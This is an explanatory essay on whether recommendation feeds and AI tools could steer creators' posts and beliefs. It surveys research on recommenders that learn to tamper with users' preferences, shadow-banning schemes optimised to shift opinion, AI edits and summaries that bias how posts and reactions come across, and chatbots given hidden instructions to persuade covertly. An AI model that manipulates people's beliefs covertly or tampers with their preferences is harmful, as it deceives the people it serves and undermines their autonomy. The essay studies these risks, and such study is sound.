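If reactions change what creators post, a system that selected the reactions could in principle push creators in a chosen direction. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar argument about Facebook in a Twitter thread in March 2018. Morlock Elloi's *Please show some conscience* (2018) reproduces the thread. In *What Worries Me About AI*, an essay from the same month listed on his website, Chollet urges developers to give AI to users as a tool instead of using it to manipulate them.

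### Chollet's argument

Chollet starts from the fact that Facebook can measure a great deal about its users and control what they see. An AI system with both abilities can check a person's opinions, change what the person sees, and keep checking and adjusting until it observes the opinions its operator wanted. This is reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial and error as Mara's rule for likes, except that the software is the learner and its reward depends on Mara's behaviour.

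Chollet says this control covers what people read, whose feedback they get, and who sees their political posts. In the same thread, he claims that people are easy to manipulate, for example through positive and negative social reinforcement. Advertisers have long used such reinforcement, but weakly and without targeting.

A system that chooses who sees each post could use that choice to steer one person. Suppose the operator wants a creator, Mara, to praise heat pumps. The system shows her favourable posts to people who like heat pumps and her critical posts to people who will attack her for them. It then checks her next post and chooses its viewers the same way.

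Platforms do choose viewers, so that part of the argument is sound, but it is less clear that they can observe beliefs. A platform records what Mara posts, watches and likes. If she began to praise heat pumps only to win approval, the system would count that as a success, and it could run for years without detecting that her private opinion hadn't changed.

The system also has to predict who will approve. X's published model doesn't separate friendly replies from angry ones, so it could not reliably sort Mara's readers by approval. Adding that distinction would probably not be hard, since researchers have already trained software to recognise outrage in tweets.

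The weakest step in the argument is the one from reinforcement to belief. Chollet concludes that if Facebook made these choices for many years, it would in effect control its users' political beliefs. The experiments on likes are evidence only of a change in what people post. The Leipzig experiment found no such effect on private opinions, but it tested a single round of approval rather than years of it.

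Chollet thought this hadn't already happened mainly because AI was not good enough. In 2018, the bots that tried to sway public opinion were primitive, and deep learning had only started to reach newsfeeds about two years earlier. That obstacle is now much smaller. X, for example, ranks its whole main feed with a model using a design adapted from a language model.

Chollet did not think the argument applied equally to every large technology company. Nautilus reports that he called that comparison lazy and pointed to Facebook's newsfeed as the difference. But Google owns YouTube, which also chooses who sees each video, and so who can comment on it. The argument seems to apply to any platform that selects audiences, possibly even if no one there intends to steer people.

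### Which methods require a lie?

Choosing viewers is only one way to control the responses a creator sees. A platform could also change how it presents viewers' reactions or add reactions of its own.

| Method | What the platform changes | Does it require a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing viewers | Who is able to react | No |
| Ordering comments | Which reactions the creator reads first | No |
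| Displaying counts | Which totals the creator sees | No, if the totals are accurate |
| Summarising comments with AI | How the creator hears about the reactions | No, if the summary is selective but accurate |
| Adding artificial respondents | The reactions themselves | Yes, if they pose as people |

Suppose Mara's post criticising heat pumps gets 60 friendly comments and 40 hostile ones. If she usually reads ten, the platform can order the comments so that all ten are hostile. It could tell her that 40 people disagreed and not mention the other 60. If four readers accused her of misleading homeowners, an AI summary could accurately mention that several did. In each case, she would get the wrong idea of her audience without reading anything false.

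The creator is misled because she infers that the reactions she sees are typical, which platforms don't usually claim. Checking each comment, count and summary for accuracy would therefore miss the manipulation.

Artificial respondents, unlike real ones, have to be invented. An account openly labelled as AI makes no false claim about what it is, but the creator may value its approval less. Fake people can also be exposed, as Srinivasan's bots on Reddit were. A platform that selects real critics avoids this risk, because they mean what they write and will defend it if Mara answers them.

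### A worked example

Suppose the system shows a post in which Mara praises heat pumps to 1,000 people, 900 of whom agree with her. A tenth of the people on each side react, so she gets 90 approvals and 10 attacks. When she criticises heat pumps, the system finds 1,000 people of whom 900 disagree, and she gets 10 approvals and 90 attacks. Let the reward be

R = (approvals − attacks) / all reactions

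This gives +0.8 for praise and −0.8 for criticism. If she expects nothing at first and has a learning rate of 0.1, the rule V ← V + a(R − V) raises her expectation for praise to 0.08 after one post and 0.152 after two. After n posts it is

V = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After ten posts of each kind, she expects about +0.52 for praise and −0.52 for criticism. To turn these expectations into a choice, psychologists often use a logistic rule:

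P(praise) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V_praise − V_criticism)))

The sensitivity, s, determines how much the difference matters to her. At 0 she chooses at random, and at higher values she picks the better-received view more consistently. With s = 2, the exponent is about −2 × 1.04, or −2.08, and she praises heat pumps about 89% of the time, up from 50% before the system intervened.

The system can steer Mara while treating both kinds of post the same way. People who agree with praise of heat pumps also disagree with criticism of them, so it can show everything she writes to the same 900 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics. It needs data on readers' views of heat pumps, but it doesn't have to classify the posts. This would also look fair, because both kinds of post would reach the same number and mix of people.

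A weaker selection still has some effect:

| Viewers who like heat pumps | Reward for praise | Expected reward after ten posts | Chance she chooses praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.52 | 89% |

These results depend on the invented values. The 89% falls to 84% with a learning rate of 0.07, which best fit the Spanish legislators, and to 63% with a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 2. The results also depend on Mara minding the attacks. If any reaction counts as attention, each kind of post gets her 100 reactions and she learns nothing from the system's choices. Some creators do seem to be like that, and Cheng and colleagues found that people posted more often after negative feedback.

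A real creator probably wouldn't write ten posts of each kind. After three or four bad receptions, Mara might give up criticising heat pumps. Her expectation for criticism would then stay low, because the rule only updates it when she posts criticism again. If the system later resumed showing her posts to a balanced audience, she might not find out.

The example models only what Mara expresses. She could go from praising heat pumps half the time to nearly nine times in ten without changing her beliefs. Her view of what her audience thinks would probably change, since nine in ten of the people who react to her seem to like heat pumps. Her own belief would change only if she did something further, such as taking those reactions as evidence.

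Two published models use the same kind of learning but interpret it differently. Banisch and Olbrich treat the gap between the two expected rewards as conviction. In *The dynamics of opinion expression* (2019), people belong to one of two opinion groups, and feedback changes how willing they are to speak. Only neighbours who are also willing to speak give feedback. This second interpretation requires fewer assumptions about belief and suggests another way to steer a debate. A platform could discourage one side from speaking without changing anyone's opinion, and each person who went quiet would leave the others on that side with one fewer supporter.

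### A simulation of selective shadow banning

*Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) describes a method a platform could use to shift opinions by hiding posts from only some followers. Chen and Zaman tested it only in simulations.

Each user in their model has an opinion, θ, between 0 and 1, and changes it after reading other people's posts:

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ nⱼᵢ × (1 − uⱼᵢ) × f(θⱼ − θᵢ)

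The left side is how fast reader i's opinion is changing. On the right, nⱼᵢ is how often j posts to i, uⱼᵢ is the share of those posts that the platform hides from i, and f is the effect of one post. A post moves the reader towards the poster by 0.003 of the gap between their opinions, as long as the gap is no more than 0.1. If the gap is larger, the reader ignores the post.

A post from someone at 0.65 moves a reader at 0.60 up by 0.00015, and a post from someone at 0.55 moves the reader down by the same amount. A post from someone at 0.90 has no effect on this reader. A platform trying to raise opinions will therefore hide the 0.55 poster from this reader, but leave the same person's posts visible to a follower at 0.50, because they pull that follower up.

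Once a day, the simulated platform calculates how much each follower link helps or hurts its goal and hides posts on the most harmful links. Chen and Zaman let it hide an average of 5% of posts across all links, though it could block any single link completely. The platform makes the best choice for each day, because planning a whole year ahead would take too much computation with millions of links. Choosing one day at a time makes the task a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve even when it is very large.

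To get realistic starting points, Chen and Zaman used two Twitter datasets, one about the 2016 US presidential election and the other about the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests) protests in France. They took 30,000 users from each dataset, half on each side, and used a neural network to estimate each person's opinion from their tweets. The networks and starting opinions came from real people, but Chen and Zaman calculated everything that happened afterwards.

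After 365 simulated days, the average opinion in the election network was 9% higher with shadow banning than without it, and 12% higher in the French one. A 9% rise from the middle of the scale would move an opinion from 0.50 to about 0.545. Shadow banning meant to drive people apart raised the variance of opinions by 40% in the election network and 60% in the French one, while shadow banning meant to bring them together lowered it by 7% and 23%.

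The shadow banning policy could look neutral or even biased against the side it was helping. In the election network, the platform was trying to move opinion towards Trump, but on the first day it shadow banned Republicans at a slightly higher rate than Democrats. In the French network, it was trying to help the protesters, but it shadow banned their supporters at nearly three times the rate of their opponents. The platform hides mild supporters' posts from stronger supporters because those posts would make the stronger supporters more moderate. The bias can therefore be detected only by checking which posts are hidden from which followers, not by counting the banned users on each side.

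The method has limits even in the simulation. Hiding posts can't move anyone past the most extreme opinion already in the network, since people only move towards posts they see. Bots can, because they add new posts. The platform also has to suppress its chosen links heavily. When Chen and Zaman let it hide less than half of the posts on any one link, there was hardly any effect. But raising the overall limit above 10% added little, so most of the effect seems to come from a small number of links.

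The main assumption is that people's opinions shift towards those in posts they roughly agree with. Chen and Zaman tried 15 combinations of how far a post shifts a reader's opinion and how large a difference of opinion the reader tolerates, and shadow banning helped the platform towards its goal in all of them. But they did not test a version in which posts don't shift opinions at all, or one in which a post pushes away readers who disagree with it.

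The simulation also leaves out the influence that matters most for Mara, which is how other people's reactions to her posts change her beliefs. Every simulated post expresses exactly what its author believes, and users change their beliefs only through what they read. Hiding Mara's posts from her followers would therefore affect the followers but not her. Chen and Zaman did not model this influence, but a platform could adapt their method by predicting how each possible viewer would react to a post and hiding it from those whose reactions would push her away from the belief the platform wants her to hold.

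### A simulation of AI that edits posts

A platform can also change what people tell each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that improve a user's post before others see it, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. In the paper's example, someone drafts a post suggesting that AI might be useful for personalising education, and the software returns one that urges everyone to embrace AI. The writer prefers the new version and publishes it.

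The researchers first measured whether this happens with real texts. Nine models from five families drafted or improved posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software then rated the human and AI versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In a set of tweets, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models had broadly similar biases. The researchers left out any AI version that took the opposite side from the original, since the original's author would probably not have posted it.

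The ratings are open to some doubt because software could score a more polished or enthusiastic style as a more favourable opinion. The researchers checked this by telling the models to adopt various ideologies, and the biases shifted in the expected directions. That makes the ratings more credible, but style could still account for part of the difference.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if many people used such a model. Everyone in the simulation starts with an opinion and partly sticks to it:

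xᵢ(t+1) = λ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

Here λ is how stubborn a person is, Wᵢⱼ is how much person j influences person i, and f is what the AI does to j's opinion before i sees it. In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, ν. The researchers compare this effect to an invisible neighbour whom everybody listens to and who never changes their mind.

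Small edits add up because readers who have shifted write their next posts from the new position, and the AI edits those too. If everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced across the network and the AI edits every post, the final shift in average opinion is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the shift from editing everyone's post once

Suppose average opinion is 0.40, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. Editing everyone's post once moves the average post by a tenth of the gap, or 0.04. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9 and opinion settles near 0.48. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and it settles near 0.59. (These values are invented.)

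The researchers also ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using edits measured from Gemma and randomly generated opinions. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias. The largest shifts came when users were not very stubborn, so this figure depends on a level of stubbornness that the researchers chose. No people read the edited posts, so the study can't show whether real readers would change their opinions.

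Replies are posts too, so the same software could alter the responses a creator gets. If it softened objections when Mara praised heat pumps and sharpened them when she criticized heat pumps, she would hear from the same people but get a different impression of their views. The people who replied would have approved the wording, so it would be hard to say that anyone had lied to her.

The same study includes an audit of X's "Explain this post" button, which prompts the AI model Grok to write background on a post. The researchers used X's published prompt to request five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, which produced 1,170 separate claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

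The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. When they removed the guideline that asks Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, neither bias was statistically significant. So a single line of instructions can bias an AI's account of a political post, whether or not X meant it to. Another AI model judged which side each of Grok's claims was on, and the researchers did not measure how people reacted to the output. The feature is also meant for readers rather than creators. But YouTube already gives creators AI summaries of their comments, and a line in the prompt for those summaries could bias what creators learn about their audiences.

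### Experiments with people

Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, tested whether a score from an AI could compete with approval from other users. They recruited Americans online, and 496 passed an attention check. Each participant saw four questions on subjects such as immigration or military spending and, for each, picked which of four comments they would most like to post.

GPT-4o, a language model, rated the four Reddit comments from 0 to 10 on principles from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive engagement. Two had many upvotes but a low AI score, and the other two had few upvotes but a high AI score. Each participant saw one question with no scores, one with only the upvote score, one with only the AI score and one with both.

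| Scores shown | Chose a comment the AI preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Upvotes only | 50.9% |
| AI score only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

With no scores to guide them, about two-thirds of people already chose a comment that the AI rated highly. Upvotes lowered that share by 16.3 percentage points, and the AI score raised it by the same amount. When participants saw both, the two influences roughly cancelled out, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from showing no scores at all. Compared with showing upvotes alone, adding the AI score raised the share by 17.6 points. (The paper gives this difference as 32.6 points, which is actually the gap between showing only the AI score and showing only upvotes.)

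A platform could therefore offset the crowd's influence on what people choose to post just by showing its own score beside the votes, without hiding any of them. Wu and Zhao wanted to encourage more constructive comments, but a platform could base the score on anything, including agreement with a political position.

The label may have increased the AI's influence. Participants saw the AI's rating labeled "Expert Score", with no explanation of who the experts were. Wu and Zhao warn that people could misuse the authority of such a label. The experiment didn't test an honest label, such as "AI rating", which might have had less influence.

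Participants were also choosing among other people's comments, with no real audience and nothing to lose. The AI favoured a constructive tone over a sarcastic one but did not favour either side of the issue, so this is better evidence about how people will argue than about which position they will take. Wu and Zhao did not ask participants what they believed before or after the experiment.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested an AI that adapted to the participant, as the system in Chollet's loop would. Neither the AI nor the crowd in the earlier experiment did this. People chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if they won a reward or a sad face if they didn't. The AI's task was to make them prefer the square the researchers had picked in advance.

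The AI had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 choices, so it could not simply reward the target square more often. People received a reward only if they chose a square when a reward was assigned to it. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done a similar task. They had the AI practise steering this network until it was good at it, then tested the AI on 157 people online.

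Those people chose the target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might lead one to expect 50%. The AI tended to put rewards on the target when it predicted that the person was about to choose it, and it used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Both squares had the same number of rewards, but people received more of them from the target. A feed could do something similar by giving Mara's critical posts their share of friendly readers after she had stopped checking the comments.

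The AI did slightly better against the model of people it practised on, at 76.4%, than against real people. A platform would also have to practise on an imperfect model of its users, but it could keep correcting that model as they used the site.

Detailed models of how people learn seem useful for this kind of steering. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a competition in which academic teams designed reward schedules for the same kind of task. Schedules based on mathematical models of choice biased participants more than those based on general psychological principles. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competing teams, explains that some schedules were fixed in advance and others could respond to each choice as the participant made it.

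People differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed behaviour in a two-option task like this one and in one that required people to hold back a response. They classed 36% of people as resistant, and found that behaviour before the manipulation predicted how susceptible someone would be. A platform with years of records on each user could perhaps make the same prediction and concentrate on the people it was most likely to influence.

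The participants chose between squares and had no reason to prefer either one. Mara, by contrast, has a boiler, readers who email her and several years of published opinions on heat pumps. She may also notice that her audience has changed and wonder why, which is harder to do when the feedback is a smiling face.

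## Could a feed do this without anyone intending it?

A feed trained only to raise engagement can change what creators post even if nobody wants it to. In the simplest case, creators adapt to whatever reactions they get, without any planning by the feed. More worryingly, training could produce a feed that changes people because the changed people bring in more engagement. Researchers have produced this effect in simulated viewers, but nobody has shown it in creators on a real platform.

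### Predicting people or changing them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that software for predicting clicks can become more accurate either by getting better at predicting people or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. If someone clicks on a random half of posts about heat pumps, no way of predicting their clicks will be right more than about half the time. If the feed turns that person into an enthusiast who clicks on 95% of those posts, always predicting a click will be right 95% of the time.

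The same reasoning applies to creators. A creator who always writes the same kind of post is easier to match with an audience, and one who writes more often gives people more to react to. So engagement could rise if the feed made Mara more predictable or more productive.

Training would favour this only if the feed's choices affect what Mara does later, the reward counts the results of what she does later, and training gives those results enough weight.

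Say the feed can show her next post to one of two groups. The first group would give it 100 reactions. The second would give it only 80, but their warm comments would encourage her to post more, which would bring 10 extra reactions every week from then on. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives one step later by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. If each step is a week, the second group is worth

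80 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 80 + 10γ / (1 − γ)

This is more than 100 whenever γ is above two-thirds, and it is 170 when γ is 0.9. The figures are invented. The first group scores higher if γ is 0, because only immediate reactions then count, if Mara ignores her comments, or if the reward covers only the reactions to this one post. The software can arrive at the second group by trial and error, without any concept of influence.

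### Simulated feeds that change their viewers

Sometimes software would score better if it changed people, but its training method never leads it to do so. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they tested whether a different training method could reveal it.

In one test, a program chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the program would ignore future rounds and defect every time, and under ordinary training it did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate did better over time and multiplied, so the programs often ended up cooperating.

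The researchers also built a toy news feed in which showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic. Interests would have shifted under any training method, so the relevant result is that they shifted faster and further with the outer loop. Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news feed.

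Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied feeds designed to plan ahead. They distinguish a learned strategy from a side effect by saying that a feed exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

In one simulation, a feed made 30 recommendations to one person. It chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time and earned a reward for each click. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, a simplified version of what some studies of polarisation have found.

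After training, the feed spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations identifying a left-wing user's preferences. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked.

The strategy earned the feed about as much reward as a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept to the most successful source. A company could therefore have avoided tampering without losing much reward, but repeated training kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform.

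Planning ahead made a larger difference in a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers compared a feed trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-term engagement. They also scored the items users chose against the users' initial preferences and against the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The latter were a rough substitute for how tastes change naturally.

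| Items scored by | Short-term feed | Long-term feed | Long-term feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed got the most engagement, but it gave users nothing of value, judged by their original preferences. For the last column, the researchers added the other two scores to the reward, which in effect penalised the feed for changing people's preferences. This reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-term feed pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

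A company would want to know about such shifts before releasing a feed, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past choices to predict how people's preferences would change under a new one. Its estimates were sometimes far off, but they ranked the penalised feed above the unpenalised one. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

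### When creators respond too

These simulations include people who click but no creators. More recent work often treats a feed's influence as a normal part of prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, as when people alter their finances to get a better credit score. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the feed, its users and its creators as one system, in which creators shift towards formats that earn engagement.

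Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, worked out where such a system could end up. Each user and creator in their model is an arrow of length 1, pointing in some direction in a space of tastes. Users turn towards creators whose posts they like and away from those whose posts they dislike. Creators respond to their viewers in the same way:

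new v = v + η × average of (±u), rescaled to length 1

Here v is the creator's arrow, u is a viewer's arrow and η is how quickly the creator adapts. The sign is positive for viewers who like the post and negative for those who don't. Mara's arrow starts at 40°, and η is 0.1. If the feed shows her post only to viewers at 0°, who like it, she turns toward them, to about 37°. If it shows the post only to viewers at 180°, who dislike it, she turns away from them, also to about 37°.

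Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and creators adapt slowly enough compared with users, almost any starting point leads to a single cluster or two opposite ones. They did not work out how long this would take. Showing people a wider range of creators speeds this up, because creators then have overlapping audiences and adapt in similar directions. Limiting each user to the k best-matching creators can preserve more variety overall. With 50 creators and k set to 10, five clusters can be stable, though each user then sees very little variety.

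The feed in this model follows a fixed matching rule and does not learn, so the clustering is only a side effect. Creators change their style to get better ratings, but the model doesn't include their beliefs. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) instead assumes, as Banisch and Olbrich's model does, that feedback changes creators' opinions. In the 2026 model, that feedback comes only from users who consume the creator's work.

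A platform can also change the mix of published opinions without any creator changing their views or style. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes toxic posts from both sides of a debate by the same rule. Everyone's ideology and tendency to be toxic are fixed, and creators decide only whether to post. Creators like approval and dislike hostility, and readers are harsher on posts from the other side.

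If a hostile reaction hurts as much as an approving one pleases, their equations give a civil creator the following expected benefit from being seen:

benefit = 0.25 − α × (share of readers on the other side)

Removing toxic posts leaves more attention for the rest, so civil posts from both sides reach more people. Whether a civil creator gains from the extra reach depends on the size of their side and on α, the weight readers give a post's ideology compared with its toxicity. If 60% of a platform's users are on one side and α is 0.5, the benefit is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.4, or +0.05, for a civil creator in the majority, and 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6, or −0.05, for one in the minority. The majority's creators therefore post more and the minority's post less. On this platform, that happens whenever α is between about 0.42 and 0.63. Below that range both sides post more, and above it both post less.

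An observer could easily mistake the result for censorship of the minority or a change of opinion. But the result depends on hostility discouraging people from posting, and Cheng and colleagues found that people posted more often after negative feedback. Bao and Liu also considered a feed that shows posts mainly to the creator's own side. When readers care strongly about ideology, this feed can bring civil minority creators back by shielding them from hostility. If moderation is weak, it also encourages the minority's toxic creators.

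In the model by Chen and colleagues, exposure is the reward for effort. The platform decides whether to show a post to one more viewer by adding that viewer's gain or loss to the gain other viewers get from the creator's extra effort. Suppose seeing a post leaves one viewer worse off by 0.4, but the extra attention leads the creator to make it worth 0.001 more to each of 1,000 others. The total is −0.4 + 1, or +0.6, so the platform shows it. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. The platform recommends only creators above a certain level of ability, and even those who barely reach that level get a sizeable audience.

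Creators in this model choose only how much effort to make. Their subject is fixed, and they have no beliefs that could change. The platform's policy is calculated from advertising revenue, but training a feed on long-term revenue could perhaps produce a similar policy by trial and error. The feed would then shape creators' behaviour without anyone having designed it to.

### Do real feeds look that far ahead?

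One objection is that real feeds mostly pursue immediate reactions. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting the chance of a brief engagement and showing whatever scores highest. X's published formula likewise adds up predicted reactions to a single post. *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, and itself aims only to improve a single session.

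This objection is weaker than it used to be. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has added rewards for deeper sessions and for new kinds of use to several parts of its platform. In experiments on live users, these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has tested a system that uses reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of each pairing of a user and a creator (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*). The system adjusts how highly the creator's posts rank for that user, and its reward counts the user's clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts. In tests on the live platform, it produced higher user satisfaction and higher profits than the methods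 it was compared with.

This system plans ahead and takes creators into account, but its reward doesn't directly count what a creator posts next. The reward could still rise indirectly, since a creator who makes more of what a user likes will get more clicks from that user. But most of the extra clicks would come from other users and count toward other user-creator pairs. If attention from one enthusiast led Mara to write posts that earned 1,000 extra clicks from 10,000 viewers, the reward for the pair of Mara and that enthusiast would rise by only about 0.1 clicks. Such a small effect would be hard to detect in training among everything else that influences clicks. It might be easier to detect for a new creator with only a few viewers.

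A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. A company that runs several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the most engaging one is doing by hand roughly what the outer loop did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. It could select a version that changes people without knowing why that version won. This is more likely to happen with viewers than with creators, though. If the company divides viewers into groups, Mara will have readers in all of them. Any change in her posts will affect every group, so the version that caused it will gain little advantage. That version would gain a much larger advantage in a test that assigned creators to different versions and counted all the engagement their later posts received.

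Platforms depend on people continuing to post, so they have ordinary business reasons to start counting creators' future output. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that a feed might avoid tampering with users by planning ahead only on behalf of others, such as creators. That might protect viewers, but a feed whose reward counted what creators went on to produce would meet all three conditions for learning to shape them.

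## How strong could the effect be, and has anything like it happened?

A feed that learned to shape creators could influence them only as much as other people's reactions can. Nobody has measured how much those reactions can change private beliefs. The best available evidence comes from experiments that changed what people read or had a chatbot argue with them, and most found small effects or none.

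### Reasons to expect little

The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind*, a March 2018 reply to Chollet, mainly objects that people are much easier to fool than to convert. Someone may believe a false news story and keep the same political loyalties, which depend more on identity and emotion than on facts. Facebook was also only one of several places people got their news. The article cites political scientist Brendan Nyhan's estimate that one more political ad changes the vote of about two people in 10,000.

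This is a good argument against the idea that a feed could turn conservatives into liberals. Mara's opinion of heat pumps should be easier to change, since few people see their heating system as part of their identity. The Verge also accepts that algorithms can reinforce beliefs people already hold, and that nearly everyone has changed their mind because of something a friend said. Approval from regular readers may be more like a friend's opinion than like an advertisement.

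Two large experiments later supported the sceptics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources made up 36% of what those participants saw, compared with 54% for the other participants. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, and seven of the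 eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

Nyhan and colleagues point out that removing agreeable posts might have less effect than adding them. They also could not undo any effect that years on Facebook had already had on their participants.

Hidden persuasion by an AI chatbot had little effect on people's opinions in one experiment, though an AI that argues with people might do more than a rearranged feed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard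 deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The hidden version had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. But lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

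0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212. And the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert figure was 0.14, so fading may account for some of the difference, although nobody randomised the timing.

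A platform that selected Mara's viewers would not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject of heat pumps, because she brings it up herself and then reads the replies. But brief messages would still be weak persuasion, since a hostile reply contains little argument and a like contains none.

### Feeds that did change attitudes

More recent experiments have found effects that the Meta studies did not. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

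In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. With 9,386 participants, they tested five ways of promoting constructive posts or reliable news. On average, hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

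Both experiments changed how people felt about the other side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead found a change in opinions on issues, but none in hostility or party loyalty. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed did not change their political views.

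The researchers explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow: the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. That could also explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since their participants had already used the algorithm for years. A simpler possibility is that the quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence than other users.

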